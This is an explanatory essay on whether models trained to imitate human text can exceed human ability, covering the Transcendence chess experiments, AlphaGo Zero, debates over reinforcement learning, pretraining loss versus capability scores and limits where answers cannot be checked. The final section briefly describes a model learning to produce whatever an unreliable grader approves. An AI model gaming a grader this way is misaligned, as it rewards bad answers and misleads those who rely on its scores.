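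METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in its original set. Compounding error still causes failures, as the Tower of Hanoi results suggest, but it has not produced a fixed maximum length for the tasks AI can complete.

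### Predicting a crowd

A model trained to imitate people could complete every task they can and still never do anything better than they do. The argument for this limit is that training rewards the model for matching human text, so a perfectly trained model would write exactly as people do.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting what people write can be much harder than writing it. He imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The person who wrote "8,051, 83, 97" only had to multiply 83 by 97. A model that has to predict what follows "8,051" must find its factors. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, the writer still needs only one multiplication, but no known method could factor the product in a reasonable time.

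Ordinary text contains milder versions of the same problem. A scientific paper, for example, describes an experiment and then reports the result. The scientists learned the result by running the experiment, but a model has to predict it from the description. A model also has to predict chemists, poets and lawyers, so training pushes it to learn things that no single one of them knows.

Yudkowsky argues that nothing in the training task stops a model at human level. His argument is not evidence that training will take a model past that level, since a model that can't factor large numbers just has a slightly higher loss. What a model can work out is also different from what it writes. A perfect predictor of weak chess players would predict exactly which bad moves they make, and it would play those same moves.

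### Chess models that beat their teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, studied when a model trained only on imitation outplays everyone it learned from. Carlini gave this as one of his examples against supposed ceilings. They first proved that it cannot happen in a simple setting. If all the players are equally represented in every position, a perfectly trained model that samples from its own predictions does only as well as the average player.

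The result changes if the model always picks the move to which it gives the highest probability. Suppose one player always finds the right move in openings and plays at random in endgames, while another does the opposite. If there are ten legal moves, a random choice is right 10% of the time, so each player is right 55% of the time overall. In an opening, the model's prediction averages the two players, giving 55% to the right move and 5% to each of the others. A model that samples from this prediction is right 55% of the time, the same as the players, but one that always picks the most likely move is right every time.

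The *temperature* setting controls this. At a temperature of 1, the model samples moves from its predicted probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures favour the more likely moves. At 0.5, the program squares the probabilities and rescales them, so the right move's share rises from 55% to 93%. Near zero, the model nearly always plays its top choice, which is close to taking a majority vote among the players it learned from.

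To test this, the team trained models with 50 million parameters on human games from the chess site Lichess, which has records of about a billion games from January to October 2023. The models saw each game only as a string of text, without a board or the rules. The team capped the players' ratings at 1,000 for one model, 1,300 for another and 1,500 for a third. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

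At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 500 points above an opponent expects to score about 95%. At a temperature of 1, neither model outperformed the players it learned from.

Most of the gain came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players mostly play reasonable moves but make different blunders, so a vote among them removes the blunders.

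The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not exceed a rating of 1,500. Zhang and colleagues think this is because better players make more similar moves, and they found less variety in the games this model was trained on. A vote helps only if people make different mistakes. If 60% of players make the same mistake in a position, a model that picks the most common move will make it every time.

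The researchers describe the effect as removing errors, and say it is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not. A rating of 1,500 is also far below those of the best human players. The experiment disproves the general claim that an imitator cannot beat its teachers, but the gains from imitation plus voting seem to level off quickly.

### Practice instead of demonstrations

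The ceiling also holds only if the learner has nothing but demonstrations to learn from, a condition people rarely state. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which had learned partly from human games, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. In 2017 the company introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and learned only by playing against itself. After three days and 4.9 million games of training, it won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee.

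DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to imitate human games. This network was the stronger player at first, but the self-taught program overtook it within a day, despite being worse at predicting professionals' moves.

AlphaGo Zero had two advantages that most tasks lack. It could simulate the game perfectly, and the rules settled who had won.

Reinforcement learning gives language models similar practice on tasks with checkable answers, but it needs some attempts to succeed. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, there is only a 1.6% chance that a group of 16 attempts will include a success. If it solves the problem once in a billion attempts, it will practically never have a success to learn from.

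### Does practice add new abilities?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual puzzles, and counted a problem as solved if any one of k attempts was right. The trained models solved more problems when k was 1, but the base models (the ones without reinforcement learning) solved more when k was in the hundreds.

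A hypothetical example shows how both can happen. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt. It solves two on average with one attempt per problem, and about 99 with 256 attempts per problem. Suppose that after reinforcement learning the model always solves 80 of the problems and never solves the other 20. It then solves far more problems than the base model when each gets one attempt per problem, but about 19 fewer when each gets 256.

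Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, and can narrow the range of problems the model solves. They found that learning from a stronger model's solutions could widen that range.

One reply is that many of the base models' successes were lucky. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition that both sides used as a test, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt only if the answer was correct and another model judged the reasoning to be correct too. By that measure, the trained model they tested on recent AIME problems stayed ahead however many attempts each model got. But Yue's team had read a sample of solutions to hard problems and found correct reasoning in most of them, so luck may not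 explain the whole result.

Another reply is that the training runs were too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mixture of tasks. On some logic puzzles, the starting model failed however many attempts it got, while the trained model nearly always succeeded. On some mathematics tests, where the starting model was already good, the range of problems the model could solve stayed the same or shrank after training, as Yue and colleagues had found.

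Most of this evidence comes from small public models, and the answer may depend on the task and the amount of training. The phrase "can already do" also needs care, because a program that typed tokens at random would produce every solution too, given enough attempts. If a base model gets each step of a ten-step problem right 20% of the time, it solves the whole problem about once in 10 million attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises the figure to 90% per step, the model solves it 35% of the time, which is a new ability for anyone who can't make 10 million attempts and recognise the right one.

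### GPT-4o and o3

The leading companies' models show how much this can matter at a larger scale. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage, so if two models have similar losses, their later training can be roughly compared. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary of Kaplan's post, lists the losses and capability scores of four OpenAI models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
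|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Epoch AI scores GPT-4 at 126 on its release in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo at 128 in April 2024, so 13 months of earlier progress had added less than two points. Anthropic's models showed a smaller version of the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well but scored 130, 133 and 140.

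More changed between GPT-4o and o3 than the reinforcement learning that Lorica credits. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) points out that companies started using more reinforcement learning at about the time that models began writing out their reasoning at length and using more computation per answer. Extra computation raised o3's score on the ARC-AGI puzzles from 75.7% at the standard spending limit to 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, according to the test's creator, François Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). GPT-4o had scored 5%, though o3 had also trained on the test's public examples.

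Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, takes a view close to Yue's, writing that the various other methods are "mostly *harnessing*" the intelligence that comes from prediction. Raschka similarly holds that pretraining gives a model its knowledge and later training lets the model use it. Mowshowitz, by contrast, reads OpenAI's loss record as showing that almost all the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining.

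These views are compatible. Which training stage produced an ability also matters less than it seems to the question of a ceiling. If reinforcement learning only brings out abilities the model already has, then imitation had given the model more ability than its ordinary answers showed.

### A proof that nobody had written

On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had posed in 1991, and they formalized the proof in Lean the next day. The conjecture is, roughly, that a wave that focuses to a sharp peak at a single moment cannot stay that sharply focused over an interval of time. The proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room a needle needs to turn. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

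No demonstrator had this proof, so no training text could have contained it. The models must have relied on techniques from papers that people wrote, as every mathematician does. A majority vote like the one in the chess experiment cannot explain the result by itself, because nobody had a correct proof to vote for. Voting might still help with individual steps, many of which some mathematician could have found. The claim that a model trained on human text can never go beyond what people have worked out is false, whatever the mixture of imitation and practice.

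### Where no program can check the answer

The remaining objection is that models surpass the people they imitate only where a program can check the result, as it can for a game of Go, an answer to a competition problem or a Lean proof.

Some of the evidence from 2026 supports this. In April, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it examined, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. All three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, and Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up similarly.

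The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but it does not fully fit the objection because a computer scores it too. A model gets five attempts to submit working code for an unusual problem, without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained their models for such conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change in speed hard to detect.

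METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America reports that models designed new tests of AI systems, and that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, even though two of them had the highest scores on its capabilities index.

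These results are from late 2026, and a low score at one date does not establish a limit. To find a limit, researchers would have to give the same open-ended tasks to several generations of models and see no improvement. The tests do suggest that a high score in mathematics is a poor predictor of a model's judgment.

The limit behind the objection is conditional because it depends on which tasks have an easy and reliable check. Companies already train models on ratings from humans and other models. Raters can often recognise a better answer than they could write, so this training can also make a model more capable than the people it imitates.

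Unreliable checks cause the most trouble on hard tasks. Suppose a model gives a good answer 1% of the time, and a grader approves every good answer but also 5% of the bad ones. Out of 10,000 answers, the grader approves 100 good ones and 495 bad ones. More than four fifths of the rewards go to bad answers, and the model learns to produce the kinds that the grader approves.

Slow feedback is a separate problem. AlphaGo Zero finished about 19 games a second, each with a clear result. Someone who chooses a new research direction may wait years to find out whether it was a good choice.
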